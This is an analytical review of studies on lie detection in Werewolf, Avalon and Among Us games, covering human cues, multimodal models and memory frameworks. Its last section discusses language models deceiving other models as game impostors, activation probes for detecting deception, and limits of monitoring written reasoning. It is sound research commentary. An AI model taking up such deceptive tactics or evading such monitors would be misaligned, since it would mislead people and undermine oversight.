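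Song and colleagues tested whether models are too easily swayed by forceful speakers by rewriting the players' speeches as neutral summaries, without commands such as "vote out player 10". For Gemini-2.5-Flash, the average of the two decision scores rose from 49.6 to 52.9 per cent, while its speech score fell from 57.6 to 54.9. DeepSeek-R1 showed a similar pattern. With only 33 votes, an improvement of about three points is well within what chance could produce, though it is plausible that removing orders would help a model to vote independently and that removing tone would make motives harder to read.

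Since a winner's choice isn't always the best one, it would also help to compare the models with a simple rule, such as voting for whoever has been accused most often. If this rule matched the winner's vote 70 per cent of the time, the best models' scores would be weak evidence of their ability to detect deception.

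## What face, voice and gesture add

GPT-4o-mini's main score on MIDA comes from the transcript alone. A model tested this way would read Anna's claim to be a Villager but never see her make it. Watching her would help only if liars look or sound different from honest players and the model can detect the difference. Psychologists have plenty of evidence on how liars behave, most of it from laboratory experiments.

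### How differently liars behave

In *Cues to deception* (2003), Bella DePaulo and colleagues combined 1,338 estimates of how 158 behaviours differ between liars and people telling the truth. Liars were less forthcoming, told less convincing stories and seemed more tense, but many of the behaviours had little or no connection with lying.

The usual measure of such a difference is called d:

d = (average when lying − average when truthful) / standard deviation

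The typical cue had a d of about 0.10, ignoring its direction. If half of all statements are lies and the behaviour follows a bell curve, someone who uses such a cue as well as possible will be right about 52 per cent of the time. Voice pitch, which tends to rise when people lie, had a d of 0.21 (about 54 per cent accuracy). In studies that gave people a reason to succeed, the d for pitch was 0.59 (about 62 per cent accuracy), while in the others it was close to zero. Motives that concerned a person's self-image strengthened the cues more than money did, so players who want to look clever on television might show stronger cues than friends playing at home.

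Some researchers object that the meta-analysis examined behaviours one at a time, and that several weak cues could add up. Ten independent cues with a d of 0.2 each would have a combined d of √(10 × 0.2²), or 0.63, and allow about 62 per cent accuracy. The gain would be smaller in practice because real cues overlap. A tense speaker, for example, may have both a higher voice and a stiffer posture.

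Timothy Luke argues in *Lessons From Pinocchio* (2019) that even the published effects may be far too large. Suppose the true d is 0.10 and many teams each compare 20 liars with 20 truth-tellers. A team gets a statistically significant result only if its estimate exceeds about 0.64. If journals prefer significant results, readers mostly see overestimates. Luke's simulations suggest that this bias, together with small studies and few estimates per cue, could have produced many of the strong effects in the literature.

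### How well people read the signs

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined results from 24,483 people who judged whether others were lying, without training or special aids. They were right 54 per cent of the time. They recognised 61 per cent of truthful statements but only 47 per cent of lies, so they leaned towards believing the speaker. They were more accurate when they could hear the speaker than when they could only see them.

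People might be bad at spotting lies because they look for the wrong signs, or because the right signs are too faint. In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) tested both explanations by comparing the behaviours that make people suspicious with those that accompany lies. Among the causes of suspicion, an impression of incompetence had a correlation of 0.59 with being judged deceptive. The two sets matched quite well, and Hartwig and Bond concluded that weak cues are the main limit on accuracy.

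The same two explanations apply to models. A model could fail to detect that Anna's voice has risen, or it could detect the rise but gain little from it.

### Box of Lies

In *Box of Lies*, Soldner, Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea (2019) tried to detect lies in a game from the American television programme *The Tonight Show*. The host, Jimmy Fallon, and a guest sit on either side of a wall with a hole through which they see each other's face and upper body. They take turns opening one of nine boxes and describing the object inside, truthfully or not, while the other player guesses whether the description is true. The dataset has 25 videos totalling 2 hours and 24 minutes, with 68 rounds, 39 of them deceptive.

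Two annotators coded what each player did with the eyebrows, eyes, gaze, mouth opening, lips, head and face as a whole. Agreement between them, measured by average kappa, was 0.61 for the host and 0.64 for the guests, which is reasonable for this kind of work but well short of perfect. Camera changes sometimes hid part or all of a face.

The team then gave a classifier three kinds of information:

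- **Language:** the words used, their grammar, 80 psychological categories of words, and numerical representations of word meaning.
- **Behaviour:** the share of each utterance that a player spent on each facial expression or head movement. Five seconds of headshaking in a ten-second utterance counts as 50 per cent.
- **Dialogue:** how the speaker's behaviour had changed since the previous utterance, and how many truthful and deceptive utterances there had been so far.

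Soldner and colleagues report that face, voice and gesture all provide useful information for detecting deception. Their best classifier was right 69 per cent of the time, better than random guessing and better than the contestants.

That result is hard to interpret. The annotators labelled every utterance deceptive unless it accurately described the object, reasoning that each player's general aim is to deceive. As a result, 82 per cent of the 1,049 utterances are deceptive, although only 57 per cent of the rounds are. One published example of a deceptive utterance is the question "Ever heard of a boy band called Backstreet Boys?", which would be NEUTRAL under MIDA's rules. Labelling every utterance deceptive would be right 82 per cent of the time on the full data. The 69 per cent is impressive only if the classifier was given roughly equal numbers of deceptive and non-deceptive utterances,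 as the team assumes in putting random guessing at 50 per cent.

The dialogue information is a more serious problem because it includes the correct labels of earlier utterances, which a real opponent doesn't have. A player who has just told three lies about a toaster is probably still lying about it, so a classifier can use those labels to detect the next lie without any facial data.

The comparison with people is also uneven. A contestant makes one guess about a whole description, after being able to question the other player, while the classifier classifies each utterance. There were only 68 human guesses, so chance could move the contestants' score by about 12 points either way. More than half the utterances come from Fallon, so the classifier may have learned his habits and may not work as well on other people's lies.

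In *Multimodal deception detection using automatically extracted acoustic, visual, and lexical features* (2020), Zhang, Levitan and Hirschberg used software to measure the voice, track points on the face and transcribe the speech. They reached 73 per cent on the same videos, which shows that researchers can match the earlier result without annotating behaviour by hand. But the dataset still has the same host and the same broad definition of deception.

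On the Ego4D part of MIDA, Kang and colleagues tested the method from *Box of Lies* and one that Pérez-Rosas, Mihalcea and two other colleagues developed in 2015 for videos of real trials. The *Box of Lies* method labelled 9 of the 127 factual statements correctly and had an F1 of 3.7 for lies. The trial method labelled 15 correctly and had an F1 of zero for lies. Both methods also had to handle a third label, NEUTRAL, which they were not designed for. Still, these scores provide no evidence that what worked on the talk show or in court also works in a Werewolf game.

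### Small gains from video in Werewolf Among Us

Lai and colleagues measured how much video helps a model recognise persuasion strategies, such as accusing or defending. They passed the words through a text model and the video through a program that others had trained to recognise everyday actions, then combined the outputs. The table gives the average F1 over the six strategies.

| Text model | Ego4D, text only | Ego4D, with video | YouTube, text only | YouTube, with video |
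|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.2 | 56.7 | 68.9 | 69.9 |
| RoBERTa | 57.5 | 58.3 | 70.4 | 70.6 |
| Multi-task BERT | 58.6 | 59.8 | 68.4 | 70.6 |

Video raised all six averages, by between 0.2 and 2.2 points. The Ego4D gains are too small to mean much, because BERT's text-only score there had a standard deviation of 2.5 points across runs that differed only in their random starting values. The YouTube scores varied less. When the models had the five preceding utterances, adding video raised the average by at most 1.4 points.

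Lai and colleagues say that video helped most with accusations, questions and calls for action, probably because players point, raise their hands or turn their heads. This is plausible, but it fits poorly with their YouTube results, where the largest and most consistent gains were for defence (1.8, 2.3 and 5.5 points) and RoBERTa became slightly worse at recognising accusations. Perhaps people also move in a recognisable way when they defend themselves, or the classifier learned something about the scene that coincides with being accused.

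The video program probably missed a lot. The team left it unchanged during training, so it couldn't adapt to the game, and the frames showed the whole table without marking the speaker. The gains are therefore a low estimate of what video could add to this task. They don't directly measure how well video reveals lying, since a Werewolf and a Villager may both point at the person they accuse.

### What happened when GPT-4o-mini saw the players

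Kang and colleagues tested lie detection by giving GPT-4o-mini the usual transcript from the Ego4D games and adding different kinds of information about the players.

| Added to the transcript | Binary accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 39.4 | 44.5 |
| One video frame | 38.6 | 47.0 |
| Three video frames | 35.4 | 46.6 |
| Face and body | 26.0 | 35.7 |
| Face and voice | 27.6 | 38.3 |
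| Body and voice | 33.9 | 35.7 |
| Face, body and voice | 15.0 | 31.4 |

Adding one frame raised macro-F1 by 2.5 points, which Kang and colleagues take as confirmation that judging deception requires visual cues. But the model classified one fewer of the 127 factual statements correctly. If the published accuracies are correct, it gained about 25 correct answers overall, so the improvement came from recognising more NEUTRAL utterances. This raises macro-F1 partly because the model mistakes fewer jokes and questions for true or false claims. A picture of someone laughing could well help with that, but it is a different task from detecting lies.

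Adding images also made some easy tasks harder. GPT-4o-mini's F1 for recognising declarations of identity fell from 84.4 to 77.5 with one frame and to 73.2 with three. "I'm a Villager" is a declaration whatever the speaker's face looks like, and the model still had the text, so the images must have interfered.

With face, body and voice together, the model labelled 19 of the 127 factual statements correctly, down from 50. It also did worse on NEUTRAL utterances. Its average recall over the three labels was 30.8 per cent, slightly below the 33.3 per cent expected from random answers.

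The model must have handled the extra material badly, because weak cues alone can't explain such a large drop in its score. Someone who learns nothing from Anna's face can ignore it and judge her words as before, so useless information should leave the score roughly unchanged.

### Describing the cues before judging

To help models use these cues, Kang and colleagues designed the Social Chain-of-Thought, which makes a model describe a player's behaviour before deciding whether the player is lying. It has three steps:

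1. Describe the face, body or voice. For a face, the model scores nine expressions, such as fear or happiness, from 0 to 1 and notes what the eyes, eyebrows and mouth are doing.
2. Use this description and the conversation to infer what the speaker knows and wants.
3. Choose a label and justify it.

In the experiments the model did the last two steps together. The team tested each kind of cue separately on two models.

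| Cue described | GPT-4o-mini, binary accuracy | GPT-4o-mini, macro-F1 | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, binary accuracy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.4 | 44.5 | 33.9 | 48.8 |
| Face | 32.3 | 47.1 | 27.6 | 45.8 |
| Body | 37.8 | 47.2 | 29.1 | 46.1 |
| Voice | 36.2 | 46.4 | 30.7 | 46.5 |

Macro-F1 rose for GPT-4o-mini and fell for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Binary accuracy fell in all six cases, and Kang and colleagues rightly warn against reading the gains as a better ability to tell truth from lies.

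Some of GPT-4o-mini's gain may come from reasoning in steps. When the team asked it to reason step by step without describing any cues, its macro-F1 was 45.9 and its binary accuracy was 40.9 per cent. The three versions of the Social Chain-of-Thought averaged a macro-F1 of 46.9 and a binary accuracy of 35.4 per cent. Describing the cues added one point of macro-F1 but lowered accuracy on the factual statements by more than five points.

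The wording of the instructions might contribute to this. "Neutral" is both one of the nine expressions and one of the possible answers, so a model that has just described Anna's face as neutral may be more likely to label her claim NEUTRAL. Renaming the expression "relaxed" would be an easy way to test this.

The descriptions also leave out much of what a person at the table would notice. The instructions for face and body refer to a single image, which can't show a headshake or a smile that vanishes too quickly. For the voice, the model gets three numbers: loudness, average pitch and jitter, a measure of how unsteady the pitch is. It compares them with general reference ranges, such as 165 to 255 hertz for a woman's pitch. If Anna normally speaks at 190 hertz and rises to 205 when she lies, both values are in the normal range, so the comparison doesn't show the change. Yet the research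 on pitch concerns such differences between lying and telling the truth. Loudness is even less comparable between players, because it depends on how far they sit from the microphone.

Cropping the pictures to the speaker removes the listeners, whose reactions may also reveal deception. Soldner and colleagues describe a 2018 experiment by Sen and colleagues in which questioners in an interrogation game made different facial expressions when the other person lied to them. In Werewolf, a partner's face during Anna's claim might reveal more than Anna's own, since she has prepared for the moment and the partner may not have.

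### Does video harm reasoning in *MISID*?

Lin and colleagues conclude that video makes models worse at strategic reasoning. Their text models average 45.1 per cent for identifying roles, compared with 34.4 per cent for the video models. However, the video models are about one point better at detecting lies, which contradicts their claim that the text models do better on every strategic measure.

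These averages also come from different sets of models, with only three models in both. DeepSeek-R1, the best at identifying roles, was tested only on text, while several low-scoring versions of Qwen were tested only on video.

| Model | Role, video | Role, text | Lie, video | Lie, text | Hidden intent, video | Hidden intent, text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 46.2 | 51.9 | 50.2 | 49.8 | 39.8 | 41.2 |
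| Grok-4-Fast | 53.4 | 57.7 | 53.8 | 61.5 | 32.7 | 40.9 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 13.5 | 17.3 | 30.8 | 34.6 | 22.1 | 23.3 |

All three models identify roles better from text than from video, by an average of 4.6 points, which is less than half the gap between the overall averages. Text is also ahead in every other comparison in the table except GPT-4o's lie detection, where the two scores are almost equal. But the differences are small. If the test had about 26 cases, as the scores suggest, Qwen3.5-Plus got only one more lie-detection case right from text than from video.

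Lin and colleagues gave the text models written descriptions of behaviour in place of the video, so these models had more than the dialogue to work from. A text model asked about Vera, the Werewolf who pretends to be the Witch, might read that she shook her head slightly as she made her claim, whereas a video model would have to detect the headshake among minutes of other movements.

The experiment therefore compares two ways of presenting behaviour, and the text models' lead is evidence that descriptions are easier for models to use than footage. That lead doesn't show that models do better without information about behaviour. Lin and colleagues do not say who or what wrote the descriptions. If the writers knew that Vera was lying, they may have mentioned her headshake and omitted the many innocent movements around it. A third test with only the transcript would show how much the descriptions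 contribute.

Lin and colleagues also report that video models often describe what the words lead them to expect. When Vera says "I'm the Witch" while shaking her head, such a model might report a confident nod. This would be a failure of perception, but the researchers don't report how often it happens. They cite the video models' average of 29.7 for hidden intent as a consequence, though the text models, which have no footage to misread, average only 34.2. One way to measure the error would be to show a model the same silent clip with two different transcripts. If its description changes with the words, it isn't relying on the picture. FRACTAM, the team's framework, is meant to prevent this error by turning the sound and video into factual descriptions before reasoning begins.

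### Poor perception or weak cues?

Both explanations are probably partly right. GPT-4o-mini's performance collapsed when it received every kind of cue, which is strong evidence that it used the information badly. Newer models may detect more than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024, but the psychological research suggests that even a model that detected every cue would gain only a little from a stranger's face and voice, because liars barely show such cues.

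To separate the two, researchers could give one model the same statements in four versions:

- the transcript alone;
- the transcript with the video and sound;
- the transcript with notes on face, body and voice by people who don't know the roles;
- the transcript with notes of the same length that belong to a different statement.

If the correct notes help and the video doesn't, the cues are informative but the model fails to perceive them in the video. If the mismatched notes lower the score as much as the video does, extra material of any kind distracts the model. If neither the video nor the correct notes help, the cues may be too weak, the model may be unable to reason with them, or the note-takers may have missed the important ones.

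Two more comparisons would help to rule out those possibilities. A simple classifier trained on the notes and tested on new players would show whether the notes contain any usable pattern. People could also judge some statements from the transcript and others from the full recording. If people do better with the recording and the model doesn't, the model is missing useful cues in the recording. If people don't do better either, weak cues become the more likely explanation.

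The notes should compare each player with that player's own earlier behaviour, so that a rise in Anna's pitch counts even when her voice is still within the normal range. The test should also use equal numbers of true and false claims, and far more claims than MIDA's Ego4D games provide. With 127 statements, the 95 per cent interval around a score of 50 per cent is about 9 points either way, but a cue as strong as pitch in the 2003 meta-analysis would raise accuracy from 50 to only about 54 per cent. Narrowing the interval to 4 points either way takes around 600 independent statements.

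## How models track facts and beliefs over many turns

Kang and colleagues reported that GPT-4o-mini's binary accuracy on the 127 factual statements in MIDA's Ego4D games fell from 39.4 to 13.4 per cent (from 50 correct labels to 17) without the earlier dialogue. Its recognition of persuasion strategies hardly changed. Average F1 rose from 53.9 to 56.3, while joint accuracy fell from 62.9 to 61.9 per cent.

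The score fell well below random guessing, probably because the model answered NEUTRAL more often. Without the dialogue, its overall accuracy rose from 66.3 to 72.2 per cent, which means it recognised more of the questions, jokes and guesses.

The dialogue therefore made the model more likely to commit to an answer, but this doesn't show that it helped the model catch lies. Even with the full dialogue, the model's F1 for lies was only 9.1, so most of the 33 extra correct answers were probably about honest statements. Kang and colleagues do not report the F1 for lies without the dialogue, which would settle the question.

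### Why a lie may show only as a conflict

Anna's "I'm a Villager" sounds like Clara's. It becomes suspicious when Boris says he looked at Anna's card as the Seer and saw a Werewolf. The Seer acts before anyone swaps cards, so if Anna means the card she was dealt, a swap can't explain the difference. One of them must be lying or mistaken, but the conflict doesn't show which.

Conflicts between players' claims and a public event are more informative, because the event is firmer evidence than another player's word. In Avalon, for example, only evil players can sabotage a mission. If both members of a two-person team claim to be good and their mission fails, at least one of them is lying.

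To detect any of this, a model needs a record of who said what and when, the rules of the game, and a way to work out which statements can be true together.

### Early evidence from Avalon

Stepputtis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Horizon Dialogue Understanding for Role Identification in the Game of Avalon*, tested whether language models could identify players' roles over a long game. Their version has six players. Merlin, Percival and two Loyal Servants are good, while Morgana and the Assassin are evil. In each round, a leader proposes a team for a mission and everyone votes openly on it. The team's members then vote secretly on whether the mission succeeds, and a single vote against it makes it fail. Evil wins if three missions fail. Good wins if three succeed, unless the Assassin can then identify Merlin, who has known the evil players from the start.

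The team recorded 20 games among 30 people, who typed 2,384 messages. Because the players typed, the log has no faces or voices, but it contains everything they told one another. The games average 119 messages, compared with 64 utterances in the Werewolf games that Lai and colleagues collected.

GPT-4, GPT-3.5-turbo and Llama-2-13B had to label every player in six test games as good, evil or Merlin. They received the chat, the game state (proposed teams, votes and mission results), or both. The researchers also compared giving the models the full history with giving them only the current round and their own labels from the round before. The second method cut the average input from 2,844 to 974 tokens.

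The table gives GPT-4's F1 for evil players.

| What GPT-4 received | Current round and earlier labels | Full history |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Game state | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.46 | 0.58 |

Random guessing scored 0.34, and people who read the same logs scored 0.72.

The full history gave better results than a list of labels in every row. This makes sense because the list leaves out the reasons for the labels. If GPT-4 wrongly labels Morgana as good in the first round and keeps only that label, it no longer has her exact words when a later event makes them look suspicious. Combining the chat with the game state gave the best result, but the 0.03 margin is too small to mean much with 12 evil players in the test.

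More history didn't help every model. Llama-2's score for evil players based on chat alone fell from 0.39 to 0.27 when it received the full history. All three models are now old, and current ones can handle much longer texts.

GPT-4 also did better on the shorter Werewolf games, with an F1 of 0.66 for players whose roles involve deception. Stepputtis and colleagues suggest that length explains the difference, though the two games also differ in rules and roles.

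Evil players who lied more often were more likely to identify Merlin, perhaps because Merlin gave himself away by trying to correct their lies. If so, a lie can be useful even when nobody believes it, and its purpose may become clear only from the replies. This finding is tentative because the team tested several such relationships on just 20 games.

### Working out which roles are possible

Some of the reasoning in Avalon is simple elimination and requires no dialogue. In a six-player game with two evil players, there are 15 possible evil pairs. If a two-person mission fails, at least one member of the team is evil, which leaves nine pairs. If a mission by three of the other four players then fails as well, each team must contain exactly one evil player, so six pairs remain and the player on neither team must be good.

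Xu, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *CSP4SDG*, built a program that does this kind of elimination. A language model turns the game log into a list of constraints, and a solver then scores each possible assignment of roles, *a*:

S(a) = (product of the weights of the claims that fit a) × (1 + sum of the weights of the suspicions that fit a)

The rules and public events first remove every impossible assignment. A direct claim such as "I am Percival" then multiplies the score of each assignment it fits by a large number, while a vague suspicion or a vote adds a small amount. Dividing each score by the total turns the scores into probabilities.

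The researchers tested the solver on the earlier Avalon games, giving it only public information. In games where no good player lied about their role, the solver identified 34 per cent of the exact roles. Random guessing identified 27 per cent, and a language model that read the log without the solver identified 14 per cent. When the language model also received the solver's results, it reached 19 per cent, which was still below random guessing.

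The solver reached 28 per cent using only rules and events, and 33 per cent when it also used the players' direct claims. However, it gains from these claims by treating them as probably true, not by detecting lies, so a false claim can lead it to the wrong answer unless something else rules the claim out.

*Bayesian Social Deduction with Graph-Informed Language Models* (2025) describes a similar approach, in which a language model interprets the conversation and a separate probabilistic model updates beliefs about players' roles.

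Saad and colleagues instead trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to track how suspicious each player seems. After each round of a simplified Avalon game, the model reviews the history and writes the case for each player being good and the case for their being evil. It then gives the player a suspicion rating on a five-point scale and describes what the player believes. For strong suspects, it also describes what they want others to believe. On 25 games that it hadn't trained on, the best version outperformed GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V4-Pro and matched Claude Opus 5.5.

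This is an impressive result for a small model, but those games came from the same automated process as its training data. Fixed rules chose the teams and votes, and language models wrote the dialogue. The trained model may have learned patterns specific to that process, which the larger models had no chance to learn. Every trained version also had a higher F1 than the untrained Qwen3-8B on 20 games between people, which is better evidence that the training taught it something general.

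### MIDA's memory board

Kang and colleagues' Dynamic Social Epistemic Memory (DSEM) gives a model written notes about each player. After every statement, the model receives the statement, the conversation so far and part of the notes, and returns a list of changes to the notes. The model is instructed to add only what the evidence supports and leave the rest unknown. Before the model judges a statement, the program gives it the conversation and a short extract from the notes.

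Suppose Boris has just said, "I looked at Anna's card and she's a Werewolf." Good notes might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Initial role | Boris: Seer, according to him |
| Night actions | Boris: says he looked at Anna's card |
| Observed information | Boris: says he saw a Werewolf |
| Heard during the day | Anna: heard Boris's accusation |
| Known facts | None yet, since Boris may be lying |
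| Connections | Boris accuses Anna |

The notes also have fields for players' reactions, patterns over time and a short history of events. When Anna later says she is a Villager, Boris's accusation appears beside her claim in the notes.

The main risk is that the model records a lie as a fact. If it enters "Anna: Villager" under known facts, it may later treat Boris's honest accusation as the lie. The model is instructed to be cautious, but the format doesn't require a source for each fact. It would be safer to record who made each claim, when, and whether anything besides their word supports it.

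With DSEM, binary accuracy rose by 2.3 points for both models tested, from 39.4 to 41.7 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and from 33.9 to 36.2 per cent for Qwen2.5-VL-7B. Macro-F1 rose by 3.3 and 1.6 points respectively. Kang and colleagues conclude that these results support using structured memory.

A gain of 2.3 points on 127 factual statements is three more correct answers. GPT-4o-mini might, for example, have corrected ten wrong answers and changed seven right ones to wrong. If the notes made no real difference, a split at least that uneven would still occur about 63 per cent of the time. Asking GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, a much simpler method, gained two correct answers, one fewer than the notes.

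Other kinds of help lowered the model's binary accuracy. It fell to 29.9 per cent with a memory that retrieved earlier passages, and to 12.6 per cent with instructions to break the problem down into what each person knows and believes. DSEM also did not make up for the harm from extra sensory information. Binary accuracy with DSEM was 25.2 per cent when the model had information about the face and 27.6 per cent when it had the voice.

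Large gains were perhaps unlikely, because the model already had the whole conversation and the notes only reorganised it. A game of One Night Ultimate Werewolf also lasts only a few minutes, so there is little to keep track of. The games in *MISID*, with up to 555 turns, would be a better test of whether such notes help.

### How FRACTAM builds a case

FRACTAM, which Lin and colleagues proposed together with *MISID*, works in three stages:

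1. **Describe.** A multimodal model describes the video and the sound of each utterance separately. Its instructions allow only physical facts, such as a headshake or a pause. The program stores these descriptions with the spoken words.
2. **Retrieve.** A search looks through the earlier utterances and their descriptions for those most relevant to the current one.
3. **Reason.** A language model links the current utterance and the retrieved facts into an explicit chain of evidence, then bases its answer on that chain.

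The second stage begins by ranking the earlier utterances twice, once by shared words and once by similar meaning. It combines the two rankings with this formula:

score = w₁ / (η + r₁) + w₂ / (η + r₂)

Here r₁ is an utterance's rank by words, r₂ is its rank by meaning, w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the two rankings, and η is a constant that reduces the advantage of the very top ranks.

Take Vera, the Werewolf who says, "I'm the Witch, and I saved player 7 on the first night." The search might find two earlier statements. Player 5 said, "The Witch must have saved someone on the first night," which ranks 1st by words and 6th by meaning. Vera said, "I've got no special power," which ranks 12th by words and 1st by meaning. With η = 10 and both weights set to 1, the scores are:

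- Player 5's remark: 1/11 + 1/16 = 0.153
- Vera's denial: 1/22 + 1/11 = 0.136

Player 5's remark scores higher than Vera's denial, although the denial contradicts her new claim. Doubling the weight for meaning reverses the order, giving the denial 0.227 and the remark 0.216. These ranks and settings are invented because Lin and colleagues do not publish the values they used.

The highest-scoring candidates from the first search go to another model, Qwen3-Reranker, which reads each one together with the current utterance and selects the most relevant. It can move Vera's denial to the top if the denial is among these candidates, so the order of the first search's results matters only if one of the statements scores too low to be included.

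In the third stage, the language model might record that Vera denied having a power, now claims to be the Witch, and shook her head as she made the claim. None of this proves that she is lying. The Werewolves' attack on player 3 does prove it, but a model that has only what the village heard cannot retrieve that attack by searching. An explicit chain of reasoning at least lets a reader see how weak the evidence is.

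### What FRACTAM improved

Lin and colleagues ran ten text models with and without FRACTAM. The table shows the averages and the results for Grok-4-Fast, which had been the best at detecting lies.

| Measure | Average without | Average with | Grok-4-Fast without | Grok-4-Fast with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 45.05 | 53.31 | 57.69 | 55.56 |
| Identity reasoning | 43.54 | 51.80 | 47.62 | 49.75 |
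| Lie detection | 44.25 | 49.89 | 61.54 | 59.80 |
| Lie reasoning | 42.51 | 47.29 | 50.65 | 45.10 |
| Hidden intent | 34.22 | 42.79 | 40.85 | 40.01 |

Grok-4-Fast got worse on four of the five measures, perhaps because it was already finding the relevant facts in the dialogue and the search removed some that it needed. The other nine models improved on all five. GPT-5.1 gained most on hidden intent, from 36.46 to 52.83, and Qwen3.5-Plus gained most on identity, from 17.31 to 37.82.

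Even with FRACTAM, average lie detection is no better than chance. If the test had about 26 cases, as the scores without FRACTAM suggest, the average gain of 5.64 points is roughly one and a half cases per model. The agreement among nine models is encouraging, but they probably judged the same few cases, so it is weaker evidence than nine independent tests would be.

Part of the improvement in hidden-intent scores may come from the scoring method. When a model makes fewer mistakes about roles and lies, the cap on intent scores applies less often, so the scores rise even if the explanations are no better. FRACTAM also prompts a model to cite key facts and link them logically, which is what the judge rewards. The explanations may therefore match the marking scheme better without showing a better understanding of the players.

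It is also unclear whether the models answered the same cases both times. Of the identity and lie scores with FRACTAM, only GPT-4o's 53.85 per cent for lies is possible on a single run of 26 cases. The scores could be averages of several runs, or they could come from a different set of cases, which may have been easier.

Some gains are identical to two decimal places, which neither explanation readily accounts for. GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.1 both gained 12.70 points on identity, and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-Max both gained 6.84. On lie detection, DeepSeek-R1 and GLM-4.7 both gained 7.94. None of these gains corresponds to a whole number of half marks out of 26. Anyone who wants to build on the results should ask the team for each model's answer to each case.

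Lin and colleagues did not test the stages separately, so it is unclear which ones helped. The models without FRACTAM already received written descriptions of behaviour, which suggests that retrieval or the evidence chain produced much of the improvement, unless FRACTAM's own descriptions were better. Rerunning the same cases with one stage removed at a time would show which stages helped. The comparison should also include a model that receives the full dialogue, answers several times and is scored on its most common answer, because FRACTAM uses more computation than a single answer does.

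## How strategic games are used to detect deception by AI systems

MIDA, *MISID* and most other datasets of human games only test how well a model can tell whether a person is lying. A good score suggests that the model can follow human deception, but not whether it would deceive anyone itself or how to catch it. Researchers who study deception by AI systems therefore usually record new games in which all the players are models, and study how the models deceive one another.

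### What changes when the player is a model

If a language model plays in Anna's place, researchers can save the exact text it received about the Werewolf card and everything it received afterwards. They therefore know more about what the model knows than they would about a person, although it may still overlook or misread something.

A model also needs to believe that a statement is false before the statement can count as a lie. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, accept three kinds of evidence for a belief:

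- The text in front of the model clearly states the fact.
- The model states the fact once researchers remove a pressure to deny it.
- The model could not have done well in training without learning the fact.

Games mostly provide the first kind, since the model has read which card it holds.

Researchers can also rerun a game with the same players but deal Anna a different card, which they can't do with people who remember the first round. They can ask the model to write private thoughts before it speaks. If they have the model's weights, they can record its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Written reasoning is an imperfect label for deception, because a model can deceive without writing down its plan, and OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026).

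A model has no involuntary facial or vocal cues. Even if designers gave it an animated face, a nervous smile would be another output rather than a sign of stress.

### Among Us as a test of skill

*Among Us* (Golechha and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) presents a text version of the video game of the same name. Five crewmates and two impostors move around a spaceship. The crewmates try to complete their tasks while the impostors pretend to work and kill crewmates when nobody is looking. After someone reports a body or calls a meeting, the survivors talk for three rounds and vote to eject a suspect. The crewmates win by finishing all the tasks or ejecting both impostors, and the impostors win by outnumbering the crewmates or surviving until the time limit.

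At each step, a model receives its role, the rules and its recent observations. It writes a summary of what it remembers, then a plan, then an action. The instructions contain no examples of lies, but they tell impostors to choose their words carefully because everyone will vote. In one game, an impostor that had just killed a player planned to call an emergency meeting to turn attention to the others.

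Golechha and Garriga-Alonso ran 2,054 games with 18 models, at a cost of about $2,000, and rated each model with the Elo system used in chess. An impostor with rating R, facing crewmates with an average rating of R_c, has this expected chance of winning:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_c − R)/400))

After the game, the impostor's rating changes by 32 × (S − E), where S is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and E is its predicted chance of winning. An impostor rated 1,600 against crewmates rated 1,500 has a 64 per cent chance, so it gains about 12 points for winning and loses about 20 for losing. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso call this rating "deception Elo", and they calculate "detection Elo" for crewmates in the same way.

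Reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had much higher deception ratings than the other models, but were no better at detection than small models. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso conclude that progress in AI favours deception over detection. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so this may no longer hold. The ratings measure winning, which also depends on other skills. An impostor can win by planning efficient kills, and crewmates can win by completing their tasks without suspecting anyone.

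### How the probes work

A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso trained theirs on Phi-4, a Microsoft model with 40 layers, in four steps:

1. Split a set of labelled texts into 80 per cent for training and 20 per cent for testing.
2. Run each text through Phi-4 and save the activations after layer 20 for the last ten tokens. Each token gives a list of 5,120 numbers, h.
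3. Find weights w and a constant b so that the score σ(w·h + b) is close to 1 for deceptive texts and close to 0 for honest ones. The function σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
4. Apply the probe to the test texts, including those from other datasets.

Results are reported as AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen deceptive text scores higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

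One probe was trained on RepEng, a dataset of contrasting honest and dishonest examples unrelated to Among Us. The table shows how well it detected deception in the game when Phi-4 received different amounts of text.

| Text that Phi-4 received | All actions | Speech only |
|---|---|---|
| The action alone | 0.653 | 0.984 |
| Plus the player's written reasoning | 0.948 | 1.000 |
| Plus its observations | 0.938 | 0.967 |
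| Plus the instructions with its role | 1.000 | 1.000 |

These scores are very high for a probe that was not trained on the game, but the last row is not impressive because the instructions include "You are an Impostor". The written reasoning often reveals the role too.

The most interesting score is the 0.984 for speech alone. If Phi-4 received only speech, it had no facts to check a claim such as "I was in Electrical" against, so the probe must have picked up something about how impostors talk, such as a habit of casting suspicion on others. This could be useful, but it differs from recognising that the speaker knows a statement is false.

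The labels make it hard to separate deception from being an impostor. GPT-4o-mini scored every action from 1 to 10 for lying and for deception, after reading the player's role and private thoughts. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso checked some of the scores by hand but don't report how often they agreed with them. They acknowledge that the deception label is very closely correlated with being an impostor. A probe that recognises impostors will therefore seem to recognise deception, even when the impostor says something harmless.

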